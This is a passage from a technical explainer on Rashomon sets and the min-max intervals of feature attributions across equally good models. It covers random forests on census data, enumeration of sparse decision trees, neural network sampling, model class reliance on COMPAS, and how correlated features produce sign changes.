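The bound is pessimistic because it may use a different forest for each case, while a real forest has to make all the predictions itself. In an invented example, three trees estimate the probability that each of two people earns more than $50,000 a year, and both people do. Tree A gives 0.9 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, tree B gives 0.6 for both, and tree C gives 0.2 and 0.9. A forest is wrong about a person if its average is below 0.5:

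| Forest | First person | Second person | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |

No forest is wrong about both people, but each person has at least one forest that is wrong about them, so the bound for *m* = 2 is 1. If the threshold were 0.5, all four forests would qualify, but the method would reject *m* = 2 and keep only the full forest, so every feature's interval would be a single number.

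Laberge and colleagues first tried the bound on simulated data that follow a quadratic curve with added noise. With 1,000 trees and a permitted root-mean-square error of 1, the smallest allowable forest had 691 trees. The forests' predictions differed most at the edges of the data, where there were few cases and some trees were trained on resamples that left them out.

### Predicting income from census data

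Laberge and colleagues' main test of the method uses census records from 1994 for 48,842 people. The task is to use 12 features, including age, education and occupation, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained 1,000 trees on 80 percent of the records and computed the error bound on the rest. They accepted a bound of 0.17, about 0.03 above the best test error, so no forest in the family misclassifies more than 17 percent of the test cases. The smallest allowable forest had 798 trees.

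The bound is pessimistic, so even the worst of these forests may have an error well below 0.17, and the effective tolerance may be smaller than 0.03. The researchers trained five separate pools to check that 1,000 trees were enough to represent what the algorithm can produce. The relation between forest size and the error bound was very similar in all five.

The forests output a probability of earning more than $50,000, so an attribution is a change in that probability relative to the average over the training data. For one high earner, the forests predict probabilities from 0.76 to 0.86. A long education has the largest positive attribution in every forest with at least 798 trees, and being married comes second. Age, occupation and weekly working hours come next, but their order varies between forests.

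Predictions for another high earner range from 0.30 to 0.51, so forests in the family can fall on different sides of 0.5 for this person. Self-employment (workclass=Self-Employed) has a negative average attribution over all 1,000 trees, but its interval crosses zero. Leaving out the 202 trees with the lowest attributions for self-employment, about a fifth of the pool, is enough to make the average positive. Having no capital gains also has a negative average attribution, which varies less across the forests.

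The third person is a woman who earns more than $50,000, but her predicted probability of doing so ranges only from 0.038 to 0.196. The interval for gender=female is narrow and close to zero, so being female changed the prediction very little in any of these forests, even though gender bias would be an obvious explanation for the low predictions. Marriage raised her predicted probability, while her education and working hours lowered it.

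### What an inner approximation can prove

Every forest with at least 798 of the 1,000 trees meets the threshold, so all of them belong to the Rashomon set. But the Rashomon set can also contain smaller forests. A particular set of 300 trees may predict very well even though other sets of 300 do not, and the method excludes all of them. The family is therefore an inner approximation, and its interval lies inside the full one:

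$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}_{m:}}\phi_j(f,x),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{H}_{m:}}\phi_j(f,x)\Big]\ \subseteq\ \Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)}\phi_j(f,x),\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)}\phi_j(f,x)\Big]$$

An interval that crosses zero proves that good models disagree, because the forests at its two ends are both good and give the feature opposite signs. Finding more good forests cannot change this. Good models may still disagree when the interval stays on one side of zero, because a good forest outside the family may give the opposite sign. In the example with five trees, a bound that required all five would leave only the attribution of 0.04 and miss the four-tree forest with an attribution of −0.05, even if that forest predicted just as accurately.

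The census results therefore differ in strength. The disagreement about self-employment holds for the whole Rashomon set if the attributions are accurate. They are estimates from a baseline sample of 500 people, so an interval that only just crossed zero could result from sampling error. The finding that education ranks first for the high earner holds for forests of at least 798 trees, but a smaller good forest might rank it lower.

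*Partial Order in Chaos* goes further and suggests that, if the woman with the low predictions sued a company over such a prediction, the company could tell the court there was no chance that any of its models used gender. The interval does not support that argument. It is narrow but not exactly zero, and it covers only large forests, while the company might be using one with 100 trees.

Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 trees give being female an attribution of −0.10 and the other 940 give it zero. The lower end of the interval is then 60 × (−0.10) / 798, or about −0.008. A forest of 100 trees that includes all 60 has an attribution of −0.06, a large effect for someone whose predicted probability is below 0.20. Such a forest would rarely arise by chance, since 100 trees drawn at random would include about six of the 60. But the interval does not rule out such a forest, which may be accurate enough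 to belong to the Rashomon set.

The company could give the court better evidence by computing the attribution for the forest it used, which requires no interval. Even an attribution of zero would apply only to this woman and to the recorded gender feature, not to other features that may carry the same information. An inner approximation would be more useful to the woman's lawyers if its interval extended well below zero, because that would prove that her gender counted against her in a forest meeting the same accuracy standard.

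### Listing every good decision tree

A single small tree is easier to inspect than a forest, and for small trees the search can be complete. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list every near-optimal tree on real datasets. "Sparse" means that the trees have few leaves. The algorithm scores each tree *t* by its share of misclassified cases plus a penalty λ for each leaf:

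$$L_\lambda(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[t(x_i)\ne y_i\big]+\lambda\times(\text{number of leaves})$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than one percent of the cases. As in kernel ridge regression, the penalty can exclude an accurate model from the Rashomon set because the model is too complex.

Ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees with at most four levels of tests, and TreeFARMS avoids building most of them. It first finds the tree with the lowest score, using an existing optimiser, and sets a threshold, for instance 5 percent above that score. It then grows trees one test at a time and computes the lowest score each unfinished tree could reach if its undecided leaves made no errors. If this score is above the threshold, the algorithm discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

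For example, suppose the best score is 0.200, the threshold is 0.210 and λ is 0.01. An unfinished tree has three leaves, and its settled leaves misclassify 19 percent of all cases. Any extension of this tree will score at least 0.19 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.22, so none can qualify. Xin and colleagues raise this lower bound by using cases that have identical features but different outcomes. No tree can classify all of these cases correctly, so some errors are unavoidable even in undecided leaves.

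The algorithm never discards a tree that meets the threshold, so the list is complete. The lowest and highest attributions of a feature across the listed trees therefore give its exact min-max interval for this model class. Xin and colleagues computed the equivalent range for global importance. In a survey about coupons for bars, for example, how often people went to bars was the most important feature in all the good trees.

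A complete list also shows how many good trees other search methods miss. On one standard test problem, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, BART, a method that samples trees according to their probability given the data, produced only 488 distinct trees. In another comparison, only 196 of a random forest's 767 distinct trees met the threshold. Xin and colleagues concluded that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the Rashomon set. An interval based on such a sample could be far too narrow.

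The list of trees can be too long to store. For one version of the COMPAS data, a small leaf penalty and a tolerance of 15 percent produced 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS can draw random trees from its compressed representation of the set, and a 25 percent sample was usually enough to recover the range of global importance. A random sample gives only an inner approximation, because it may omit the tree with the most extreme attribution.

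*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) addresses the length of the list by producing trees in order of score, best first. Its algorithm, SORTD, keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a test and combines them only when it needs the next tree. If the two best subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination scores 0.20 and the next scores 0.42, pairing the best left subtree with the second-best right one. SORTD is up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and also handles regression trees, which predict numbers instead of classes.

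Because of this ordering, an analyst who stops SORTD early still has every tree below a certain score. These trees form the complete Rashomon set for a smaller tolerance, so the min-max interval is exact at that tolerance. An analyst can also run the algorithm until a tree gives the feature the opposite sign. That tree's score marks the tolerance at which sign consensus ends, like δ₀ in the linear case.

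The number of trees needed depends on the question. Arslan and colleagues compared global importance in the best 100 trees with global importance in the best 10,000. The five most important features were largely the same on 26 of 29 datasets, but the complete rankings agreed closely on only 17. Their scores summarise all the trees, while an interval depends on the two most extreme trees, which may appear late in the list.

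*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these algorithms, PRAXIS, which gives up guaranteed completeness for speed. It uses a fast approximate method to build a good tree below each possible test, and discards the test if the resulting score exceeds the threshold. The fast method may overlook a better tree, so PRAXIS sometimes discards a test that would have led to a tree in the Rashomon set. All the trees it returns meet the threshold, but it may miss others that do, so its output is also an inner approximation.

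The gain in speed is large. Heile and colleagues compared the algorithms on trees with up to five levels of tests and a tolerance of 3 percent:

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Census income | 48,842 | 209 | did not finish | 15.7 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11 million | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

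"Did not finish" means that the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. Where the complete list of good trees was available, PRAXIS found more than 98 percent of them on average for every dataset, and all of them for the census data. This high recall makes a large error in the interval less likely, but one of the missing trees could still have the extreme attribution. The missing trees are not a random sample, because PRAXIS misses particular kinds of tree.

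All three algorithms require yes-or-no features, so an analyst must first split a numeric feature such as age at a series of cut-offs. Their exact intervals also apply only to small single trees. A forest or a neural network may predict as well as the best tree but give a feature the opposite sign. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the Rashomon set to cover several model classes and their training settings. It finds that feature importance varies between classes and questions the common practice of interpreting data through a single class. Even a complete list of trees is an inner approximation of a Rashomon set that spans several classes.

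### Retraining neural networks

Neural networks have no comparable method. Their weights are continuous, so no algorithm can list all the good networks. *Partial Order in Chaos* leaves neural networks to future work, but suggests that training a few to be as different from one another as possible may be more realistic than covering the whole Rashomon set.

The usual approach is to train the same network many times with different seeds, discard the runs whose loss is too high, and compute attributions for the rest. The lowest and highest attributions for a feature form its interval. This is again an inner approximation, because all the remaining networks are good models.

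In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure with models that predict a car's next action from a description of the traffic around it. They trained 116 graph neural networks, which process objects and the relations between them, and kept the 32 that reached at least 95 percent of the best network's performance. All 100 of their boosted-tree models, which add up many small trees, met the same standard. The explanations disagreed significantly in both groups, so a higher pass rate did not ensure agreement. Spieker and colleagues compared which features ranked highest by absolute size, so their results do not show how often signs changed.

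A seed controls several random choices at once. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separates three of them: the network's starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. The researchers trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these varied, and further pools in which all three did. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets, and counted a network as good if its accuracy was within a chosen margin, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, of the best in its pool.

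The study compared attributions between pairs of good networks that predicted the same class for the same case, measuring how many top features each pair shared, for instance among the top 10 percent. On the tabular data, changing the data order or dropout usually produced more good networks than changing the starting weights, and those networks shared more of their top features. A larger Rashomon set therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attributions agree less.

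The spread of accuracy helps to explain the difference in size, because fewer networks come close to the best one when the spread is wider. On a dataset of spoken letters, average accuracy was about 86 percent whichever source of randomness varied, but the standard deviation was 1.6 percentage points when the starting weights changed and 0.9 points when dropout changed. Pools in which everything varied behaved much like those in which only the starting weights varied. On the image datasets, the differences between the sources were smaller, and widening the accuracy margin hardly changed the agreement between attributions.

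An analyst who builds an interval by retraining a network with only the data order changed may get many good networks with similar attributions and mistake that similarity for agreement among all equally good networks. Varying the starting weights as well makes this mistake less likely. However, the comparison of top features does not measure signs.

Even with a pool of 100 networks, an interval may be well short of its full width. In a resampling check, increasing the pool from ten networks to 100 reduced the typical error in the estimated share of good networks from 0.097 to 0.032, but training another network can still lower an interval's minimum or raise its maximum. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* notes that its pools capture only the good networks that its training procedures can reach.

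### Sampling from one trained network

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and many of the resulting networks may not be accurate enough to include. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, propose a sampler that needs only one trained model, called the reference model. It changes the inputs instead of the weights. For example, the sampler might multiply everyone's income by 1.2 before passing it to the network. This has the same effect as multiplying the first-layer weights attached to income by 1.2, so it produces the equivalent of another network with the same design. If that network's loss is within the tolerance, the sampler keeps it.

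The search starts from the unchanged inputs and moves along one feature at a time, while the permitted increase in loss grows in steps until it reaches the tolerance. The method chooses its steps with ε-subgradients. A subgradient extends the idea of a gradient to functions with kinks, where the ordinary slope is undefined. An ε-subgradient is a slope *s* that satisfies a looser condition. With the tolerance δ as the permitted slack, the condition is:

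$$L(z)\ \ge\ L(x)+\langle s,\,z-x\rangle-\delta\qquad\text{for every }z$$

The expression ⟨*s*, *z* − *x*⟩ is the change in loss that the slope *s* predicts from input *x* to input *z*. The sampler needs only the model's outputs for the changed inputs, not an ordinary gradient, so it can treat any trained model as a black box, including a random forest.

Li and colleagues first tested the sampler on solving quadratic equations *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0 from their three coefficients, a problem with a known answer. They measured each coefficient's importance by how much the loss rises when they scramble its values. For the exact formula, the scores are about 17.6 for *a*, 13.5 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*. They used two kinds of neural network and a random forest as reference models, and the sampled ranges contained the true scores.

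They then compared samplers on real data, including COMPAS and credit-risk records, with tolerances from 1 to 15 percent. They measured the variation each sampler found by adding up the widths of the importance ranges over all features. In the 2024 experiments, TreeFARMS found the widest total range for single features, followed by the new sampler, which found the widest range for interactions between pairs of features. Retraining from random starting weights mostly produced networks outside the Rashomon set. Collecting more models did not reliably widen the range.

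In the version published in 2026, Li and colleagues report a range comparable to or wider than the one from exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, using up to about 100 times fewer models. These results concern global importance, which has no sign. An analyst could compute SHAP or Integrated Gradients for each sampled model to get a min-max interval, but the experiments do not show how close it would be to the full interval.

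The linear example with two standardised features shows that such a search can miss a change of sign. The fitted weights were 0.3 and 0.5, the tolerance was 0.02 and the first feature had the value 1. Rescaling only the first feature changes its weight and leaves the other at 0.5. The excess loss is then the square of the change, whatever the correlation, so the weight can move by at most √0.02, or 0.141. The sampled interval is therefore [0.159, 0.441], which matches the true interval when the features are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, the true interval is [−0.024, 0.624], which crosses zero. In the model at the lower end, the second weight is 0.792 to compensate for the change in the first, and a search that rescales one feature at a time cannot reach that model.

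## What it shows when an interval crosses zero

When a feature's interval crosses zero, at least one good model gives the feature a positive attribution and at least one gives it a negative one, so the data don't determine whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. In linear regression, the interval contains zero exactly when a good model can leave the feature out. The feature may still have a real effect, and some good models may rely on it heavily.

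### How one model can contradict a claim

Suppose the bank in the loan example tells the applicant that, judging by past repayments, a settled address raised their score. Model C fits those repayments as well as models A and B do, but it gives the address an attribution of −1. The repayments alone therefore don't imply a positive sign, and the bank gets one only by choosing model A or B. One model like C is enough to contradict the claim, because the claim is about what the repayments imply.

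Coker and colleagues apply the same test to scientific results. They do not consider a result robust if another reasonable analysis could reverse it.

The test also applies to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. *Partial Order in Chaos* explains a case only if all good models place its prediction on the same side of the baseline. For the cheapest house in its price data, the good models all predicted prices well below the average, between $40,000 and $83,000, but the missing garage lowered the prediction in only some of them.

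Good models can give a feature's contribution opposite signs whether or not the feature has a real effect. In the earlier example with two standardised features, suppose the outcome depends on them with true weights of 0.3 and 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the first feature's interval is [−0.024, 0.624], which includes zero even though the feature has a real effect. *Partial Order in Chaos* trains five neural networks on simulated data with four features, the last of which has no influence on the outcome. The networks give that feature's attribution different signs, and it averages −0.15, compared with averages of 2.23 to 4.65 for the other three. An interval that crosses zero therefore doesn't establish that the effect is zero, just as a non-significant result in a statistical test doesn't.

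A feature whose interval crosses zero can still be important in some good models. The first feature's interval is [−0.024, 0.624], and in the model at the upper end its weight is 0.624, while the second feature's is only 0.208.

When an interval crosses zero, the two signs need not be equally likely, because the interval gives only its two extremes and assigns no probabilities to the values between them. In this example, if a model were drawn uniformly by area from the ellipse of good weights, the first weight would be negative only about 1.2 percent of the time. This figure is not the probability that the true effect is negative, because the definition of the Rashomon set gives no reason to treat equal areas as equally plausible.

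### The cost of dropping a feature

In a linear model, a feature whose value differs from the baseline average has an attribution of zero only when its weight is zero. The interval for the weight is ω̂_j ± √(δ[*A*⁻¹]_jj), so it contains zero when:

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{\hat\omega_j^2}{[A^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

The right-hand side is also the increase in loss from dropping the feature and refitting the model. Dropping feature *j* means fixing its weight at zero and choosing the other weights to make the loss as small as possible. Write *d* = ω − ω̂ for the change in the weights, so that the excess loss is *d*ᵀ*Ad* and the *j*th entry of *d* must be −ω̂_j. At the best refitted model, changing any of the other weights slightly cannot reduce the loss. The slope of the excess loss, 2*Ad*, must therefore be zero in every entry except the *j*th. This makes *d* a multiple of the *j*th column of *A*⁻¹, and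 the multiple that gives the required *j*th entry is −ω̂_j/[*A*⁻¹]_jj. Substituting this *d* into the excess loss gives:

$$\min_{\omega:\,\omega_j=0}L(\omega)\;-\;L(\hat\omega)\;=\;\frac{\hat\omega_j^2}{[A^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

The interval therefore contains zero exactly when the refitted model without the feature is in the Rashomon set. An analyst can check this in ordinary regression software by fitting the model with and without the feature and comparing the increase in loss with the tolerance. Coker and colleagues derive the same threshold for sums of squared errors and describe it as the loss one must sacrifice for the coefficient to become zero.

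When the two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, dropping the first raises the second's weight from 0.5 to 0.77 and increases the loss by only 0.017. This is within the tolerance of 0.02, so a model without the first feature can still count as good. When the features are uncorrelated, dropping the first leaves the second's weight at 0.5 and increases the loss by 0.09, which exceeds the tolerance. In Coker and colleagues' simulated treatment study, the interval reaches zero only at a tolerance of about 114 percent, so dropping the treatment would more than double the squared error.

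When a feature has a curve instead of a single weight, its attribution can be zero in one case without the model ignoring the feature. The invented garage example had a tolerance of 25, in squared thousands of dollars. Houses without a garage made up 5 percent of the data and had an attribution of −15. Their interval reaches zero at a tolerance of 15² × 0.05/0.95, or about 11.8. But a model that ignored garage size would have to predict the same price for every house, which would increase the loss by:

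$$0.05\times15^2+0.70\times5^2+0.25\times17^2=101$$

This is four times the tolerance, so every good model uses garage size, even though its contribution for houses without a garage is positive in some good models and negative in others. An interval that contains zero here means only that a good model can predict the average price for a house without a garage.

### Other kinds of model

When an interval crosses zero, at least two good models disagree about the sign of the feature's contribution, whatever the model class. Whether some good model also gives the feature an attribution of exactly zero depends on the class.

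In the loan example, we can build such a model by averaging the scores of models A and C, with C weighted twice as heavily as A. Its attributions are +7.3 for income, −2.3 for existing debt and 0 for years at current address, which still add up to five. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear in the model, so the new model's attributions are the same weighted average of A's and C's attributions.

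The blend is also a good model if the loss is convex, which means that a blend's loss is never higher than the same blend of the two models' losses. Squared error is convex, and so is the regularised loss in kernel ridge regression. Linear, additive and kernel ridge models also stay in their class when blended. So in these classes, whenever an interval crosses zero, some good model gives the feature an attribution of exactly zero. That model may still use the feature in other cases. The blend of A and C gives the address zero attribution for this applicant but might count it for or against someone else.

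Many other classes lack these properties. A blend of two small trees may need more leaves than the class allows. A random forest gives all its trees equal weight, so an unequal blend of two forests is usually not a forest from the same pool. Averaging the outputs of two neural networks produces the output of a larger network. In such classes, the good models might have attributions of −0.1 and 0.2 with nothing in between.

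Measuring loss by the share of wrong classifications causes a further problem, because this loss is not convex. Suppose two people both earn more than $50,000 a year. One model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 of earning that much, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Each model misclassifies one person, but their average gives each person 0.35 and misclassifies both.

In any model class, if a good model ignores a feature, it gives that feature an attribution of zero in every case, so every case's interval contains zero. An analyst can look for such a model by retraining without the feature and checking whether the loss is still low enough for the model to count as good.

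This holds for SHAP as software usually computes it, with the features treated as independent. It fails for a version that uses the known features to infer the unknown ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a linear model trained on health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. This version of SHAP gave body mass index a non-zero attribution, even though the model did not use it, because it is correlated with features that the model did use. A zero attribution from this version also does not indicate that a model ignores a feature.

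### Reading the two ends together

The sign is only part of what an interval contains. The ends also limit how large the contribution can be, which matters most when the interval crosses zero. Suppose an applicant's credit score has these exact intervals:

| Interval, in points | True in every good model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| [+6, +8] | The feature raised the score by at least 6 | Little |
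| [−3, −2] | The feature lowered the score by at least 2 | Little |
| [−4, +5] | The feature changed the score by at most 5 | The direction, and whether the change was large or small |
| [−0.2, +0.3] | The feature changed the score by at most 0.3 | The direction |

The last two intervals both cross zero. With [−4, +5], the contribution could be large in either direction, so the bank can say very little about the feature. With [−0.2, +0.3], the bank can say that the feature made little difference in any good model, which may be all the applicant wants to know. The partial order leaves out both features because they lack sign consensus, so an analyst who reports only the partial order loses this distinction.

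What counts as small depends on the decision. A change of 0.3 points hardly matters to an applicant who is 10 points above the bank's cut-off, but it could decide the outcome for one who is 0.1 points above. It is best to choose the limit before computing the interval, so that an analyst can't pick one that makes an unwelcome result look negligible.

An inner approximation, such as the narrow interval for gender in the census example, cannot establish a limit on the size of a feature's contribution, because the interval for the whole Rashomon set may be wider.

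A narrow interval also describes only the case it was computed for. With linear models, an applicant whose income equals the baseline average gets an interval of [0, 0] for income, even if income strongly affects the good models' predictions for other applicants.

### Claims about the deployed model

One objection to the whole method is that only one model made the decision. If a bank scored an applicant with model A, the attributions in models B and C had no influence on the result. Chen and colleagues support this view for loans, arguing that a refused applicant needs an explanation of the particular model the bank uses, including what to change to be accepted.

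Researchers tested this with a model that predicts defaults from the records of LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their attributions and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the usual version of SHAP than when it came from the version that shares credit among correlated features. The second version can give credit to a feature that the model does not use if it is correlated with one that the model does use, but changing the unused feature cannot change the prediction.

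The objection is correct about explanations of the deployed model. If the address has an attribution of +2 in model A, then it raised that model's score by 2 points relative to the chosen baseline, even though the interval is [−1, +2]. The bank needs only the deployed model and an accurate calculation to support that statement.

The interval becomes relevant when the bank makes a broader claim, such as that any reasonable model would have treated the address the same way, or that its data show settled applicants to be safer. Model C is a counterexample to the first claim, and its existence means that the repayments don't establish the second. The bank may also have to justify using A. Accuracy alone cannot justify counting an address in someone's favour if an equally accurate model counts it against them.

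The difference also matters for advice. An applicant who follows advice based on an explanation of model A may find that it has the opposite effect after the bank retrains its model, or at another bank that uses model C. The original explanation was correct, but it applied only to model A.

Comparing a deployed model with the range across good models can also reveal problems in the deployed model. Coker and colleagues did this for predictions of reoffending and found that some COMPAS scores fell outside the range of predictions from the models they considered reasonable. They suggest that calculation errors may explain such scores, although COMPAS may also have used information that their data lacked. An analyst with access to a deployed model could make the same comparison for attributions. An attribution outside the interval would show that the model uses the feature differently from every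 good model in the chosen class.

In scientific research, the particular model often matters very little. Chen and colleagues give the example of finding genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. They took real gene measurements from patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by the version of SHAP that shares credit among correlated features recovered more of the 40 genes than using the usual version.

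A gene with a weight of zero in the lasso may therefore still influence the response, and so may a gene whose interval contains zero. In a linear model, such an interval means that some good model can predict the response without the gene, perhaps because another gene carries similar information. A laboratory that excluded all such genes from further experiments could miss some real causes.

### Global importance and model class reliance

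Global importance answers a different question from a signed attribution, and a low value has a different meaning. The measure that Fisher and colleagues use compares a model's loss on ordinary data with its loss when one case receives the feature's value from another case chosen at random:

$$\mathrm{MR}(f)=\frac{\text{expected loss with the feature's values switched between cases}}{\text{expected loss on the original cases}}$$

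They call this ratio model reliance. Switching values leaves the feature's overall distribution unchanged but removes its connection with the outcome and the other features. They estimate the numerator by averaging the loss over all pairs of different cases in the data. They also consider subtracting the two losses instead of dividing them, which moves the value for no reliance from 1 to 0.

Model class reliance is the range of this measure over the Rashomon set. If that range includes the value for no reliance, some good model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. A signed interval that contains zero does not imply this. In the garage example, scrambling garage size increases a model's mean squared error by twice the covariance between its predictions and the true prices. This increase ranges from about 102 to 302 across the good models, far from zero, even though the attribution interval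 for houses without a garage crosses zero.

The ratio can also fall slightly below 1, the value for no reliance. This can happen, for example, when a model treats a feature as positively related to the outcome but the relation is negative, so scrambling the feature reduces the model's error. Fisher and colleagues point out that there is often another model with a ratio of exactly 1 that performs at least as well. As in the argument about blending, if reliance changes continuously between the poor model and the best one, it passes through 1 on the way. If the loss is also convex, the model at that point is no worse than the poor model.

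Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County. They trained a kernel model on 500 of them as a reference and used the other 2,873 to compute reliance. A model counted as good if its loss exceeded the reference model's by no more than about 10 percent. They compared race and sex, which they called "inadmissible" features, with age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. They also dropped each group and refitted the model, and they used bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, to estimate sampling error:

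| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Model class reliance | 95% bootstrap interval | Loss after dropping and refitting, relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | [1.00, 1.56] | [1.00, 1.73] | 0.94 |
| Age, priors and charge | 2.78 | [1.77, 3.61] | [1.62, 3.96] | 1.87 |

Some good models do not rely on race and sex at all, and scrambling these two features increases the loss of any good model by at most 56 percent. Scrambling age, priors and the charge increases it by at least 77 percent, so every good model in the sample relies more on this group than on race and sex. The bootstrap intervals overlap slightly, so this may not hold for every good model in the wider population.

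Refitting the model without race and sex reduced the loss on the held-out defendants by 6 percent, so a model can predict the COMPAS scores well without either feature. Fisher and colleagues distinguish this test from model reliance because it compares two separately fitted models and does not measure how much either one relies on a feature. The reference model still relied slightly on race and sex, with a ratio of 1.09.

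These ratios describe accuracy over all the defendants, so they cannot show whether race raised or lowered Robert Cannon's score. A model could use race to raise some defendants' scores and lower others', and its ratio would combine both effects into one number.

The range covers COMPAS itself only if some good model relies on the features as much as COMPAS does, counting any reliance through related information missing from the data. The conclusion also depends on which features are called admissible. Fisher and colleagues note that arrest rates for minor and drug-related offences differ between racial groups for reasons other than how often people offend. A count of prior convictions can therefore carry information about race, even in a model that does not use race directly.

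## Correlated features as a cause of sign changes

Many datasets contain correlated features. Large houses tend to have large garages, for example. When two features carry the same information, a model can shift weight from one to the other and lose little accuracy. If the shift is large enough, the first feature's weight crosses zero and its contribution changes sign.

### How weight moves between two features

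Take the two standardised features from the earlier example, with fitted weights of 0.3 and 0.5, a correlation of ρ and a tolerance of 0.02. Suppose a new model lowers the first weight by *t* and raises the second by *s*. Its excess loss is:

$$t^2+s^2-2\rho ts$$

The last term is the saving from compensation. For a given *t*, the cheapest choice is *s* = ρ*t*, which leaves an excess loss of *t*²(1 − ρ²). The model is still good if this is at most δ, so the first weight can move by up to:

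$$t_{\max}=\frac{\sqrt\delta}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

When the features are uncorrelated, raising the second weight only adds to the loss. At a correlation of 0.9, it removes 81 percent of the cost of lowering the first. When the first feature has the value 1, *t*_max is also the half-width of its min-max interval:

| Correlation ρ | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Widening factor 1/√(1 − ρ²) | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
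| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.163 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.29 | 0.324 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.09 | 1.003 |

A correlation of 0.5 makes the interval only 15 percent wider than it is with uncorrelated features. At 0.99 the interval is seven times as wide as with uncorrelated features, and even a feature with a weight of 1 would lose sign consensus.

The second column is the variance inflation factor, which measures how much a feature's correlation with the others increases the uncertainty of its weight. Many practitioners treat a value of 10 as a sign of serious trouble, but O'Brien (2007) warns against this in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*. A fixed cut-off is also a poor guide to sign changes. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is only 5.3, but the first feature's interval crosses zero. With a factor of 10 the interval's half-width would be 0.447,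 and a feature with a weight of 0.8 would still have sign consensus.

*Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* (Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which the severity of COVID-19 is predicted from two kinds of lung damage, ground-glass opacity and consolidation. In a model that uses only consolidation, its odds ratio is 1.94, so more consolidation raises the predicted odds of severe disease. When the model also includes ground-glass opacity, the odds ratio for consolidation falls to 0.99, a very slightly negative association, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.33. The consolidation-only model is clearly less accurate, so it does not count as an equally good model. But a model with ground-glass opacity alone separates severe from mild cases as well as the model with both, so the data give little evidence about the sign of consolidation's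 contribution.

*S-values* (Leamer, 2015) restates a theorem Leamer published in 1975 that dropping one variable from a linear regression cannot reverse the sign of another variable's weight if the variable that stays has the larger t-value (its weight divided by its standard error). Refitting without a variable is a weaker test than a min-max interval, because it can miss sign changes within the Rashomon set. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9, the first feature's weight is 0.3 with the second feature in the model and 0.75 without it. Both weights are positive, but the Rashomon set also contains a model in which the first feature's weight is −0.024.

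Models can exchange one feature for another only if the features share the information that predicts the outcome, and high correlation does not guarantee this. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) gives an artificial example with two numbers that share a random first digit but have independent last digits. Their correlation is 0.99, but the outcome is the sum of their last digits. Neither number contains any information about the other's last digit, so a model needs both to predict the outcome accurately.

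Decision trees have no weights to shift, but which of two correlated features they use can still depend on chance. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so a feature chosen early can take up most of the shared signal and leave little for the other. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) gives this as the reason retraining changes the ranking of correlated features, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a general limit on such rankings. Both results are about rankings rather than signs, and a small shift can swap the ranks of two similarly important features without moving either attribution past zero, which a sign change requires.

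### Attributions for a group of features

Moving weight from one feature to another hardly changes their total. Suppose both features have the value 1 in the case at hand. The sum of their attributions is then the sum of the weights, so *a* is (1, 1) in the interval formula, and:

$$a^\top A^{-1}a=\frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the interval for the sum of the two features' contributions is 0.8 ± 0.145, or [0.655, 0.945]. The first feature's own interval is [−0.024, 0.624], so the group has sign consensus even though this feature does not. An analyst can therefore report that the two features together raised the prediction by at least 0.655, but not whether the first feature raised or lowered it.

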